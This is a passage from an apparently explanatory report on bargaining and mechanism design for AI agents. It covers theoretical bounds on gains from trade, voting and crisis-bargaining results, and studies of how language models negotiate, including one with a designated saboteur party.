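Single offers have a different weakness. They can lose most of the possible gain if the wrong side makes the offer. Fei (2022), in *Improved Approximation to First-Best Gains-from-Trade*, gives the example of a seller whose cost is 0. Suppose that half of all buyers would pay 2 dollars or more, a quarter 4 or more, and so on up to one in a hundred who would pay 100. Every price between 1 and 100 dollars earns the seller one dollar on average, so a slight change in the odds is enough to make the seller ask for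 100. The expected gain is then one dollar out of a possible 5.61. An offer from the buyer, who knows the seller's cost, would have secured the full 5.61 dollars.

### The worst case is one half

Liu and colleagues showed in 2026 that the second best is at least half of the first best for any distributions of cost and value, as long as cost and value are independent and not negative and the first best is finite. No higher guarantee is possible. Earlier work had placed the worst case between 31.7 and 73.6 percent of the first best.

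The proof allows a rule to run a deficit but subtracts α dollars from the rule's score for each dollar of deficit. By a standard duality theorem, the second best equals the score of the best rule at the least favourable α. It is therefore enough to find, for every α, some rule that scores at least half of the first best.

Liu and colleagues then look for a rule that passes this test whatever the buyer's distribution is. The score is an average over the buyer's possible values, so they require each value on its own to contribute enough. They build the rule from the lowest value upwards. At each value, the rule keeps all the trades it made at the value below. If the contribution is still too small, the rule adds trades with the cheapest sellers until it is large enough.

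The longest part of the proof shows that this construction never fails when the target is one half. This needs proving because every trade granted to a low-value buyer increases the rents of all higher-value buyers. Early corrections therefore make later ones harder, and the rule might run out of sellers with whom a trade still improves the score. The proof shows that if the construction failed for some seller distribution, it would also fail for a shorter one, so there can be no shortest failing case and therefore no failing case. *Second-Best Gains from Trade in Matching Markets* (Bei, Li and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same bound by a geometric argument that also covers many buyers and sellers and shows how an outside subsidy raises the guarantee.

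To show that the bound of one half is tight, Liu and colleagues construct a market in which most buyers have values near 0 and most sellers have costs near 100. A few buyers have a value of exactly 100, and equally few sellers have a cost of exactly 0. The budget gains money only when two of these exceptional traders meet. The best mechanism spends that money on trades in which at least one side is exceptional, such as a seller with a cost of 0 and a buyer with a value of 60, and has none left for a seller with a cost of 30 and a buyer with a value of 70. As the exceptional traders become rarer, the second best falls to 64 percent of the first best for one setting of the remaining parameter and to 51 percent for a more extreme one, with a limit of one half.

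The example depends on the order in which its two limits are taken. In the opposite order, almost nothing is lost. Losses are also much smaller under ordinary distributions. Liu and colleagues cite a follow-up by Liu, Qin and Wang, which raises the guarantee to about 72.5 percent if the figures are bounded and the buyer's distribution has a monotone hazard rate. A monotone hazard rate means that as the price rises, each further dollar drives away at least as large a share of the remaining buyers as the dollar before. The even spread from 0 to 100 meets this condition, as do many distributions one might assume for a product with a familiar price.

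### Letting chance choose who makes the offer

The mechanism that reaches the second best can be complicated, and a designer may not know enough to compute it. A simple substitute is to toss a coin and let the winner make one take-it-or-leave-it offer. In the running example, this again yields $12.50.

Letting a randomly chosen agent make the only offer always secures at least half of the second best. Hartline gives a short proof, which goes back to Ilya Segal. An agent that makes the only offer earns at least as much as it would in any voluntary, self-financing mechanism, including the second-best one. The two agents' profits as proposers therefore add up to at least the second best. Each agent proposes half of the time, so together they earn at least half of the second best from proposing, plus whatever they earn from receiving offers. In the example, a proposer earns 8.33 dollars, compared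 with 7.03 under the best sealed bidding.

In Fei's case with the seller whose cost is 0, the random proposer collects 3.30 of the 5.61 dollars, or 59 percent. As the highest value rises from 100 dollars towards infinity in the same pattern, the share falls towards one half, so the guarantee cannot be improved.

The largest share of the first-best value that can be guaranteed is still unknown. Deng, Mao and colleagues (2021), in *Approximately Efficient Bilateral Trade*, were the first to prove that some fixed share can be guaranteed, and theirs was about 12 percent. Fei raised it to about 32 percent, and Bei, Wu and Zhou (2026) raised it to 1/e, or 36.8 percent, in *The Power of Simple Mechanisms*.

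Other researchers looked for distributions on which the random proposer does badly. In 2021 two groups refuted the natural guess that it always collects at least half of the first best, one of them with an example just below 49.5 percent. In 2026 Cai and colleagues used an AI-guided evolutionary search to find a market with 48.2 percent, and Jo soon brought the figure down to 46.0. *An Improved Upper Bound for the Random-Offerer Mechanism in Bilateral Trade* (Shang and Chen, 2026) reached 43.7 percent by nesting smaller copies of a bad seller distribution inside itself. The worst case lies between 36.8 and 43.7 percent.

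The coin toss suits a designer who knows nothing about the distributions, because the agents use their own knowledge of them when they choose their offers. A third party can bargain on the agents' behalf only if it knows their plans, which depend on the distributions, so the revelation principle doesn't help here. Hartline notes that if the designer must set the rules without knowing the distributions, no truthful direct mechanism that avoids a deficit can guarantee any fixed share of the second best. eBay also leaves such choices to its users. The seller chooses a price or an auction for each item, and eBay charges a percentage fee.

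### Using the second best as a benchmark

A designer who can estimate the two distributions can work out the first best, the second best and the best posted price before any agent bargains. These three numbers serve as benchmarks for test results. Suppose that agents bargaining over computing time collect 13.50 dollars per encounter. That is 96 percent of the second best, though only 81 percent of the first best. Better prompts or models could therefore add at most 56 cents per encounter.

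If the agents gain an average of only 10 dollars per encounter, a posted price of 50 dollars would do better and cost less to run. An average of 15.50 dollars would exceed the second best, a sign that one of the conditions has failed. Individual gains vary so much that even after 1,000 encounters the average is accurate only to within about 1.50 dollars, roughly the difference between a posted price and the best sealed bidding.

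Some studies report percentages of total welfare, which includes the value of the block to a seller that keeps it, rather than percentages of the gains from trade. In the example, the best possible welfare is 66.67 dollars, and a system that never trades achieves 50, or 75 percent. The posted price of 50 dollars achieves 94 percent. Blumrosen and Dobzinski prove that for every pair of distributions, some posted price secures at least 63 percent of the best possible welfare. They also show that a price equal to the seller's median cost always secures half, even without data about buyers. Neither result guarantees any share of the gains from trade.

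All of these benchmarks depend on the assumed distributions, and a mechanism designed for the wrong ones can do worse than miss its target. In one direct mechanism for the second best, the buyer reports its value and the seller reports its cost, and the block changes hands if the value exceeds the cost by at least 25 dollars. The buyer pays the reported cost plus 25, and the seller receives the reported value minus 25. Reporting truthfully is each agent's best strategy in every encounter. The payments balance on average because the average gain per trade is exactly 50 dollars under the assumed distributions.

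If the buyers' values really lie between 50 and 100, gains are larger than the designer expected, and the operator pays out 1.04 dollars more per encounter than it takes in. If the values lie between 0 and 50 instead, it collects a surplus of 1.04 dollars per encounter and turns away trades it could have afforded. More generally, Shi and colleagues point out that a mechanism may break even on the estimated distributions but run a deficit on the true ones, even when the two are hard to distinguish from the data.

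Their remedy is to require a small surplus on the estimated distributions, large enough to absorb the likely error. They also calculate that, for figures between 0 and 100 dollars, the designer needs on the order of 10,000 observed costs and as many observed values to get within one dollar of the second best, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. Getting within 50 cents takes four times as many. These must be true costs and values, which records of past negotiations rarely contain. In the straight-line equilibrium, for example, a buyer whose value is 70 dollars offers 55.

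## Check agreements that involve many agents or no money

With the right procedure, two agents bargaining over a block of computing time lose at most half of the first best, but a group making a joint decision can lose nearly all of it. Many private goals concern joint decisions, such as whether to build a shared facility, which date to choose or how to settle a dispute, and the agents may have no way of paying each other.

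### A shared project that everyone must approve

Suppose a group of firms is considering a shared computing cluster that costs 40 dollars per firm. The cluster's value to each firm is private, independent of its value to the others, and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 dollars. In a large group the average value is close to 50 dollars, so the cluster is almost always worth building. But Mailath and Postlewaite (1990) prove in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents* that if every agent must agree, the chance that the group goes ahead falls to zero as the group grows. Their proof requires independent values and only very mild further conditions.

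The budget argument for two agents shows why this happens here.

1. A firm that values the cluster at 0 will pay nothing. Other firms could imitate it, so the rules must leave them information rents. A firm with value v therefore adds only its virtual value, 2v − 100, to the budget when the group builds.
2. The budget balances only if virtual values average at least 40 dollars in the cases where the group builds. The firms' actual values must then average at least 70.
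3. Two firms reach such an average fairly often. The best rule builds the cluster when their values add up to at least 110 dollars, which happens 40.5 percent of the time.
4. In a larger group, high and low values cancel out, and the average rarely gets near 70.

| Number of firms | Cluster is worthwhile | Best voluntary rule builds it | All firms accept a $40 fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 68% | 40.5% | 36% |
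| 10 | 86% | 3.4% | 0.6% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | less than one time in a billion | practically never |

Each firm's report matters less as the group grows. Among 100 firms, one that values the cluster at 90 dollars can claim to value it at nothing, pay nothing, and hardly change the decision. Adding traders to a market discourages such false claims, because a trader that asks too much loses the deal to a competitor, but no competitor can replace a firm whose consent the project needs.

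Krier's developer, who wants every homeowner to agree, has the same problem in reverse. Suppose each homeowner's loss is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 dollars, and the developer can pay 60 dollars per home. With ten homeowners, the project is worthwhile in 86 percent of cases but can go ahead in at most 3.4 percent.

Excluding firms that don't pay would not save the cluster at this cost. The most profitable fee is 50 dollars. Half of the firms would pay it, which brings in an average of 25 dollars per firm. A compulsory fee of 40 dollars would cover the cost but leave 40 percent of the firms worse off.

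### Choosing without payments

Groups often make decisions without payments between members, as when a company's departments choose a date or voters elect a candidate. Suppose five agents vote on when to shut down a cluster for maintenance, and ties go to the earlier date. Two want tonight and two want tomorrow. The fifth prefers Sunday, then tomorrow, then tonight. If it votes for Sunday, the other two dates tie and the cluster shuts down tonight, its last choice. It does better by voting for tomorrow, its second choice, which then wins.

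Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that changing the voting rule can't remove this problem. Their theorem covers every rule that involves no randomness, can produce at least three outcomes, and accepts any ranking of the options. Under any such rule, some agent can sometimes gain by misreporting its ranking, unless the rule always follows the same agent, called a dictator.

The proof is short for two agents and three options, A, B and C. It uses the fact that an honest rule of this kind never picks an option when both agents prefer the same alternative to it.

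1. Let the first agent rank the options A, B, C and the second B, A, C. Both prefer A to C, so the rule must pick A or B. Suppose it picks A.
2. While the first agent reports A, B, C, no report by the second can produce B. Otherwise the second agent would have gained by making that report in step 1.
3. No report by the second agent can produce C either. If one did, a second agent with the ranking B, C, A would get C, the best result within its reach. But both agents would then prefer B to C, so the rule can't pick C.
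4. The first agent therefore gets A whenever A is its favourite. The same argument shows that whenever two agents have different favourites, one of them has this power over its favourite. The second agent can't have it over B or C, because the first might want A at the same time. So the first agent always gets its favourite. If the rule picks B in step 1, the second agent is the dictator.

The theorem has some useful exceptions. No agent can gain by lying in a majority vote between two options. The same is true of taking the median when each agent has an ideal point on a scale and likes other points less the further they are from it. If three agents want maintenance windows of two, five and nine hours, the median is five. The agent that wants nine can change the median only by asking for less than five, which would move it further from nine.

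*Efficient compromising* (Börgers and Postl, 2009) relaxes the theorem's requirements by allowing lotteries and requiring only that honesty be an equilibrium. It considers two partners choosing a restaurant. One ranks Italian first, English second and Chinese last, and the other has the opposite ranking. Each values their favourite at 1 and their least favourite at 0. Each partner's value for the English restaurant is private and, in the paper's main example, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Total satisfaction is highest if they compromise on the English restaurant whenever their two values for it add up to more than 1.

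Without money, the rules must make honesty safe by lowering a partner's chance of its favourite when they raise its chance of the compromise. Suppose that when the partners don't compromise, each gets its favourite with a probability of 1 minus the value the other places on the compromise. Honesty is then always the best policy, but with values of 0.3 and 0.4 the probabilities would be 60 and 70 percent, which add up to more than 100 percent. Over all pairs of values, the average total is 116.7 percent. Börgers and Postl prove that every honest rule that always makes the best choice would need this same average total, so no such rule can exist.

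Yet the best feasible rule loses only about 0.015 percent of total satisfaction. Nearly all its differences from the ideal occur when one partner's value for the compromise is below about 0.08. Börgers and Postl repeated the calculation for 100 distributions, giving both partners equal weight, and the loss stayed below 0.025 percent.

Much of this success depends on the partners being unable to refuse the procedure. A partner that values the compromise at 0 expects a satisfaction of about 0.42 under the best rule, but would expect 0.5 from a coin toss between the two favourites. If either partner can insist on the coin toss, the best rule compromises only when the values add up to at least 1.25, and the loss rises to 2.23 percent of total satisfaction. That loss is 15.6 percent of what ideal compromising gains over the coin toss, exactly the share that the best sealed bids lose in the trade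 of computing time. Anyone setting up such a negotiation should therefore ask whether the agents can walk away before worrying about the lack of money.

A much simpler procedure also preserves the right to refuse. Each partner says yes or no to the compromise, and they toss a coin unless both say yes. A partner should say yes whenever it values the compromise above 0.5, whatever the other does. This procedure achieves 75 percent of the possible gain, the same share as the posted price of 50 dollars achieves for computing time.

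### How language models vote on a package

*Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) tested language models in a group negotiation without side payments. Five parties negotiate five issues in a project, each with four options, so there are 1,024 possible packages. Each party has private scores for the options and a private minimum. The parties take turns proposing a package, which passes if at least four of the five accept it, including the proposer. If no package passes within 15 rounds, there is no deal.

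In each game, one of the five parties secretly wanted the talks to fail. The other four could always outvote it, because every game had between 7 and 10 packages that met all four of their minimums. In the main setting, two of these four honest parties were hard bargainers. But only 47 percent of those games ended in a deal when Gemini-2.5-Flash played all the parties, and 41.5 percent when Grok-4.1-Fast did.

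Sarker and colleagues had the same parties play 20 consecutive games to test whether a record of trust would help. After each game, the agents gave each counterpart a trust score between 0 and 1 and carried the scores into the next game. By the fifth game, 82.5 to 100 percent of the honest agents' assessments in the main setting ranked the saboteur last. But the scores alone did not significantly raise the number of deals.

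The agents did better once their prompts explained how to use the scores. In a second setting, with one hard bargainer, Grok's rate of agreement was 45.5 percent without trust scores and 68.5 percent with explicit guidance and the best scoring methods. To separate the effect of the guidance from that of the scores' quality, Sarker and colleagues also gave guided agents the scores that unguided agents had formed. With one method, agreement rose from 35.5 to 66 percent. Giving everyone the same score, or random scores, produced no significant gain. Gemini identified the saboteur more accurately than Grok with its best method, but gained less from the guidance.

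In most failed games, an honest party proposed a package that met all four minimums, and a single hard bargainer rejected it together with the saboteur. This happened in around 90 percent of Gemini's failed games with trust scores. The hard bargainer had usually identified the saboteur, but it rarely recognised (in only 0.8 percent of cases) that its own vote would decide the outcome. Some agents reasoned that the package would fail anyway. A designer can address this, for instance, by telling each agent how many votes a package still needs if the suspected saboteur refuses.

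Private information does not by itself make the low rates of agreement unavoidable. DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached a deal in 94.5 percent of games without trust scores, and almost never accepted less than its minimum. This may be partly because its saboteur was less effective, since the same model played all five parties. GPT-5.4-Mini without reasoning reached a deal in 99.5 percent of games, but 67.8 percent were invalid because a party had accepted less than its minimum. The models are small, and the strongest current ones may vote more sensibly, but they may also hold out more skilfully.

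### When the fallback is a fight

When agents fail to agree on a sale, they keep what they have. After a failed settlement they may go to court, start a price war or, if they represent states, go to war. Both sides would avoid the losses from fighting if they agreed on the expected result instead. In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon gave three explanations for why rational states still fight, which Clifton (2020) summarises in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*: the sides have private information and reasons to misrepresent it, they can't commit to a settlement, or they can't divide what they are fighting over. Clifton considers the third less plausible, because the two sides could hold a lottery with the same odds as the fight.

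The second explanation applies even if neither side hides anything. Suppose two firms dispute 100 dollars, a trial costs each of them 10, and a settlement can be reopened next year. The first firm has a 50 percent chance of winning a trial today, but only a 20 percent chance next year. It expects 40 dollars from a trial now. Next year its rival could expect 70 dollars from a trial, so the first firm would get at most 30 in a new settlement. It will sue now unless the rival can bind itself not to reopen the settlement.

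The first explanation depends on what is private. In *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, Fey and Ramsay use the revelation principle to cover every procedure in which either side may still choose to fight after seeing the proposed settlement. If only the costs of fighting are private, some procedure can always keep the peace. Two firms that both put the first one's chance of winning at 60 percent can divide the 100 dollars 60 to 40, and a trial would leave both worse off. Fey and Ramsay also prove that a side can expect to gain from having low costs of fighting only if there is some risk of a fight, so a settlement that always avoids trial can't reward a firm for having low legal costs.

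A settlement is harder to guarantee when only each firm knows how strong its own evidence is. Suppose that this strength is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and that the first firm wins at trial with probability ½ + (own strength − rival's strength)/2. A firm with the strongest possible evidence then expects to win 75 percent of the time. If the firms always settle, a weak firm can safely claim to be strong because no court ever tests its evidence, so every firm must get the same expected settlement as the strongest. Each firm therefore requires at least 75 dollars minus its own legal costs, and the 100 dollars can cover both only if those costs total at least 50 dollars. If a trial would cost each firm 10 dollars, guaranteeing a settlement requires an outside subsidy of 30 dollars. Without the subsidy, some trials are unavoidable under any procedure, though the theorem doesn't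 establish how many.

A poor procedure can cause fights that a better one would prevent. Suppose that only the second firm knows the first one's chance of winning, which is equally likely to be anything from 20 to 80 percent. A suitable fixed settlement always prevents a trial if the combined costs are at least 30 dollars. If the first firm instead makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer, it will risk a trial to get a better price unless those costs are at least 60 dollars.

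### Would advanced AI systems avoid such fights?

Clifton wrote the 2020 agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies how to prevent destructive conflict between powerful AI systems. The agenda applies Fearon's explanations to such systems and warns that the losses from failed bargaining may become massively larger as the parties become more capable. Stefan Torges (2021) argues in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* that making each system do what its own side wants would not be enough to prevent conflict. For example, two firms with perfectly loyal agents can still end up in court.

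Fey and Ramsay's theorem, like the one on bilateral trade, already assumes perfect reasoning, which weakens the common objection that very intelligent agents would foresee the waste and find a settlement. The objection is stronger if AI systems can do things that states can't, such as proving their strength or binding themselves to an agreement. For example, two programs might let each other inspect copies of themselves. DiGiovanni and Clifton's *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* extends the theory of mutually transparent programs to cases with private information.

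The Center on Long-Term Risk's *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* says that disclosure and commitment could prevent some conflicts, but that competitive pressure may make it risky to adopt the necessary technology early on, and the computations may be too hard. It is also unclear how an agent would know that the copy it inspects is genuine. Some conflicts have other causes, such as a failure to coordinate or a preference for conflict itself.

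The power to commit can also make matters worse. In an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk's later agenda, two AI systems each bind a successor to demand 60 percent of a resource. They can't both get that much, and if each learns of the other's commitment only after making its own, neither can back down.

The agenda proposes a less destructive fallback. The agents bargain as they otherwise would, but if they fail to agree, they accept the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. They can do this without sharing an idea of fairness. The simulation needs honest inputs, though, because if it relies on each side's own account of its strength, both sides have the same incentive to exaggerate as they do in negotiating a settlement. The agents might also demand more once failing to agree does less harm. The Center on Long-Term Risk recognises this danger and expects agents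 to join only if doing so doesn't raise the other side's demands.

It also considers advanced systems likely to adopt such arrangements without outside help. It warns that people or early AI systems could make hasty commitments that rule these arrangements out. It has found current models mostly poor at reasoning about them, even when given substantial background material.

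## Decide how long the agents may haggle

Sealed bids and posted prices end after one step, but chatting agents can keep making offers until one gives up. More offers can lead to a trade that the first ones missed. They also take time, and an agent that expects further chances bargains differently from the start. Whoever sets up the negotiation has to decide how many offers to allow, who makes them and what the agents lose by continuing.

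### If each side knows the other's limit

In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, Rubinstein (1982) studied two players who take turns proposing how to divide a sum until one accepts. Suppose that a seller with a cost of 30 dollars and a buyer with a value of 70 dollars know each other's figures, and that each round of waiting reduces their eventual gains by 10 percent. Economists call this a discount factor of 0.9 per round. A more patient agent has a factor closer to 1.

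A proposer has no reason to offer more than the other side could get by refusing. If proposing is worth a share v of the gain, refusing is worth 0.9v, because the refuser proposes one round later. So 1 − v = 0.9v, and v is 52.6 percent. The seller asks for $51.05 and the buyer accepts at once, even though the rules allow them to haggle forever. The buyer could refuse and get a price of $48.95 in the next round, but after the loss from waiting, that would be worth the same to it as accepting now.

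The split depends on how patient each agent is, as measured by its discount factor. *Bargaining and Reputation* (Roldán, 2017) gives the first proposer's share as (1 − δ₂)/(1 − δ₁δ₂), where δ₁ is the proposer's discount factor and δ₂ is the other agent's. If the seller's factor is 0.9 and the buyer's is 0.7, a seller that proposes first gets 81 percent of the gain, at a price of $62.43.

A flat cost per round is much harsher. Rubinstein proves that the first proposer takes everything if its cost per round is lower than the other side's. In theory, an agent that proposes first and pays one cent per message would take all 40 dollars from an agent that pays two cents.

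Bergemann and colleagues summarise an analysis of more than 25 million eBay negotiations, which also found that more patient buyers got lower prices.

### A seller that keeps lowering its price

Now suppose both sides know the seller's cost is 0, but only the buyer knows its own value, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 dollars. A seller that can make one offer and stick to it asks for 50 dollars, sells half the time and earns 25 dollars on average.

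If the buyer refuses and the seller may make another offer, the seller will want to try a lower price. A buyer with a value of $55 that expects the next price to be $25 will refuse $50, because it prefers gaining $30 one round later to gaining $5 now. With two offers and a discount factor of 0.9, the seller has to work backwards from the second offer.

1. Suppose that buyers with values above x accept the first offer. The seller then knows that any remaining buyer has a value between 0 and x, and its best second ask is x/2.
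2. A buyer with a value of exactly x must be indifferent between the two offers. Waiting is worth 0.9 × x/2 = 0.45x to it, so the first ask can be at most 0.55x.
3. The seller's expected profit is 0.55x(100 − x)/100 from the first offer plus 0.9 × (x/2)²/100 from the second. It is largest when x is 84.6.

The seller therefore asks for $46.54, then $42.31, and earns $23.27. Being able to make a second offer reduces its earnings by $1.73, because only 15 percent of buyers accept the first offer, while 42 percent wait for the second.

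The seller does far worse with unlimited offers. *Foundation of Dynamic Monopoly and the Coase Conjecture* (Gul, Sonnenschein and Wilson, 1985) solves this case, and its formulas give the last two rows below. All profits account for the loss from waiting. The first best is 50 dollars.

| Offers allowed | Discount factor | Opening ask | Seller's profit | Buyer's profit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
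| One | any | $50.00 | $25.00 | $12.50 | $37.50 |
| Two | 0.9 | $46.54 | $23.27 | $15.09 | $38.36 |
| Unlimited | 0.9 | $24.03 | $12.01 | $31.98 | $43.99 |
| Unlimited | 0.99 | $9.09 | $4.55 | $43.18 | $47.73 |

Ronald Coase conjectured in 1972 that a seller who can change its price quickly ends up with almost no monopoly profit. Gul and colleagues proved it for buyers who respond only to the current price. With such buyers, the price cannot come down slowly. If it did, successive asks would be nearly equal and few buyers would accept each one. By skipping an ask, the seller would lose a few cents on a few sales but collect all its later profits a round sooner. So when rounds are short, the price falls to almost nothing within moments. Buyers foresee this and refuse anything much higher, so the seller has to open low.

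The result depends on buyers behaving in this simple way. Gul and colleagues show that many other equilibria exist when some buyers' values lie arbitrarily close to the seller's cost. If every possible value exceeds the cost by some minimum amount, the equilibrium is generally unique, and the seller's price falls to the lowest value after a finite number of offers.

A seller's principal would pay to escape this, for example by using a platform that accepts only one ask per sale. The platform's operator may disagree, because at a discount factor of 0.9 this rule doubles the seller's profit but lowers the total by 6.49 dollars. The mere possibility that the seller is bound to its price may not help the seller. Kim finds that if a bound seller chooses its price rationally, bound and free sellers both charge the competitive price immediately, unless binding is likely enough.

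### Waiting as evidence

When both figures are private, an agent can't convince the other that its limit is tough just by announcing it, because every agent would like the other to believe that. Waiting is more convincing than an announcement. Suppose a seller can get 50 dollars now or 52 a round later, but waiting reduces its gain by 10 percent. If its cost is 40 dollars, it gains 10 dollars now or 10.80 later, so it waits. If its cost is 10 dollars, it gains 40 dollars now or 37.80 later, so it sells now. An agent that holds out therefore shows that it has little to gain from the trade.

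*Strategic Delay in Bargaining with Two-Sided Uncertainty* (Cramton, 1992) describes an equilibrium in which agents signal how much they stand to gain by how long they wait. Both agents start by making no offer. The one that expects more from a trade loses more by waiting, so it makes the first offer, and the timing of that offer reveals how much it values the trade. The other agent accepts if its own gain is large enough. Otherwise it waits long enough to prove that its limit is real, then makes a counteroffer that the first agent accepts immediately.

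In one of his examples, scaled to dollars, the item costs the seller 10 dollars and is worth 40 to the buyer. Each hour of waiting reduces any gain by about 10 percent. The seller stays silent for three hours, then asks for 40 dollars. The buyer waits another seven hours and offers 25, which the seller accepts. By then the delay has reduced their combined gain from 30 dollars to 11.14.

Every worthwhile trade eventually happens in this equilibrium, but the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem still holds because delay destroys some of the trades' value. A trade that loses half its value through delay counts the same as one that happens half the time, so the second-best limit applies to slow procedures too. For the block of computing time, Cramton's equilibrium yields 9.38 dollars per encounter, one third less than the 14.06 dollars that the best sealed bids achieve. Even so, the 43 percent of sellers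 with costs above about 57 dollars would prefer Cramton's equilibrium, since they would seldom or never sell by sealed bids.

Cramton stresses that this is only one of a continuum of equilibria. He cites models in which one side makes all the offers and the expected gains fall to zero as the time between offers shrinks. A seller that revealed its cost in these models would face the Coase problem and earn nothing, so sellers put off revealing it indefinitely. He also cites an equilibrium of the same one-sided game that reaches the full second best. The theory therefore allows expected gains anywhere from 0 to 14.06 dollars. A designer who lets two agents haggle freely over a single price accepts that range, with no theoretical gain over the best one-step procedure.

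### Opponents that may never give in

An agent can also hold out because someone told it to. *Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) assumes that each side has a small chance of being stubborn, meaning that it always demands the same share and rejects anything less. A flexible agent can imitate a stubborn one and hope that the other side gives in first.

Take a gain of 40 dollars that both sides know about, and suppose that each demands 24. Giving in yields 16 dollars now. If waiting takes 10 percent an hour off the gain, holding out costs 1.60 dollars an hour, and winning would bring in 8 dollars more than giving in. An agent is therefore willing to do either if its opponent gives in at a rate of 20 percent an hour. In general, for agents A and B,

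A's rate of giving in = B's discount rate × (1 − A's demand)/(A's demand + B's demand − 1),

with both demands as shares of the gain. In equilibrium, each agent gives in at the rate that keeps the other indifferent, so in the symmetric case each flexible agent expects only 16 dollars, and a fifth of the gain is lost. If one agent in a hundred is stubborn, every flexible one has given in after about 23 hours. Two stubborn agents never reach a deal.

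If one agent is weaker than the other, it may have to give in at the start. An agent is stronger if it is more likely to be stubborn, if its opponent is more impatient, or if it demands less. Demanding less helps because the agent's refusal to give in becomes convincing sooner.

The less A demands, the more B gets by giving in, so B keeps waiting only if flexible agents in A's position give in quickly. If A holds out, it therefore soon looks stubborn.

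If stubborn agents are very rare and flexible ones can imitate many different demands, the delay disappears. The shares are then inversely proportional to the discount rates, so an agent that loses half as much as the other by waiting gets two thirds of the gain. In *Bargaining and reputation*, Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2023) ran this game in a laboratory with some stubborn players built in. The other participants imitated them, broadly as the theory predicts.

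A principal can make an AI agent stubborn with one line in its prompt. The other side cannot see that line and has to infer it from how long the agent holds out. It also can't rule out that the principal will change the line later.

Abreu and Gul find that once both sides have made their demands, the details of the procedure hardly matter as long as both can make offers often. Levin (2006), in *Bargaining and Reputation*, contrasts this with models of private values, where the outcome depends critically on who makes the offers and how quickly. A designer who sees two agents repeating fixed demands will therefore achieve little by changing the order of offers.

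### Hidden deadlines

Suppose the seller's machines will stand idle from midnight, the buyer's job can wait until 2 a.m., and neither agent knows the other's deadline. Sandholm and Vulkan (1999) prove in *Bargaining with Deadlines* that the only equilibrium outcome is for both to wait until midnight, when the seller concedes everything. Offering a compromise sooner would suggest an early deadline, so the other agent would do better to wait. In most cases, the agents' discount factors and attitudes to risk make no difference.

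A shared deadline that both agents know avoids this standoff, though many deals will still come at the last moment, as in the case with two offers. The deadline must also leave the agents enough time to think. Larson and Sandholm's *An Alternating Offers Bargaining Model for Computationally Limited Agents* considers agents that negotiate while they are still computing the best plan, and whose deadlines stop them from finding it.

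### How nine language models haggled

Liang and Xu tested how language models negotiate a supply contract through repeated offers. The seller makes a product for 30 dollars a unit, and the buyer resells it for 60. Only the buyer knows whether demand will average 80 units or 40, and the seller considers both equally likely. They negotiate a quantity and a total payment, alternating up to ten offers accompanied by free text. A perfect contract is worth about 2,160 dollars with high demand and 960 with low demand.

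A deal is always worthwhile here and only one side has private information, so almost full efficiency is possible in theory. The benchmark equilibrium takes 1.25 rounds on average. The main results come from 2,160 of the study's 9,840 negotiations, in which each of nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba played both sides.

| Models | Agreement | Rounds | Efficiency before delay | Efficiency after delay |
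|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest tier | 100% | 3.25 | 98.9% | 65.3% |
| Middle tier | 99.9% | 2.93 | 96.4% | 68.0% |
| Weakest tier | 96.8% | 2.75 | 91.0% | 65.4% |
| All nine | 98.9% | 2.98 | 95.4% | 66.2% |
| Benchmark | 100% | 1.25 | 100% | 96.4% |

Agents lost between 21 and 34 percent of the first best to delay, depending on how patient the prompts made them. The strongest models found better contracts but took longer, and they had no advantage after discounting. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max reached 98.7 percent efficiency before discounting but only 50.8 percent after it, the lowest result. Google's older Gemini-2.5-Flash took 2.45 rounds, compared with 3.75 for Qwen3-Max, and its efficiency after discounting was 79.3 percent.

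Part of the delay came from poor opening offers. In equilibrium, the seller opens with an offer that only a high-demand buyer accepts. The models instead opened with 60.5 units on average, about halfway between the two levels of demand, which suited neither type of buyer. The theory also predicts that high-demand buyers will sometimes pose as low-demand ones, most often when they are impatient. High-demand buyers did sometimes do this, but least often when they were impatient.

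The weakest tier's loss-making contracts came mostly from two models that do not reason before they answer. GPT-4o-mini had a rate of 36.2 percent and Qwen2.5-14B 20 percent, compared with 2.9 percent for Gemini-2.5-Flash, which does reason. In nearly four fifths of these cases, the buyer paid more than it could expect to earn. The buyer has to estimate revenue from uncertain demand, while the seller only has to compare the payment with its costs.

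How buyers and sellers divided the gain depended on the models' provider. When models played against themselves, buyers got an average of 40 percent with OpenAI's models, 50 percent with Google's and 70 percent with Alibaba's. These figures did not hold when models from different providers negotiated. Gemini-3-Pro, which split about evenly with itself, got 67 percent as a buyer against other providers' best models and 48 percent as a seller. Qwen3-Max got only 27 percent as a seller. A firm therefore has to test its agent against the models it will meet.

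Within one model family, the stronger model did better in either role. A GPT-5-mini buyer got 35 percent of the gain when dealing with a GPT-5.2 seller, while a GPT-5.2 buyer got 52 percent when dealing with a GPT-5-mini seller. As a seller, GPT-5.2 held out 0.43 rounds longer than GPT-5-mini and earned 251 dollars more.

Patience accounted for 90 percent of the explained variation in the split. But the models split more evenly than the theory predicts. A very impatient buyer facing a patient seller got 40 percent instead of the predicted 13.

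Patience was also a number in the prompt, and Liang and Xu asked whether a principal should enter its true one. When the principal lost 10 percent for each round of delay, sellers using any of the nine models did best on average by entering the true figure, while buyers using five of the nine earned more by appearing less patient. When the loss was 30 percent, sellers using seven of the nine models did better by claiming it was 10. But each agent received the other's setting as a fact. In practice the other side would have no reason to believe it, and both principals could misstate their patience.

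### Does waiting cost an agent anything?

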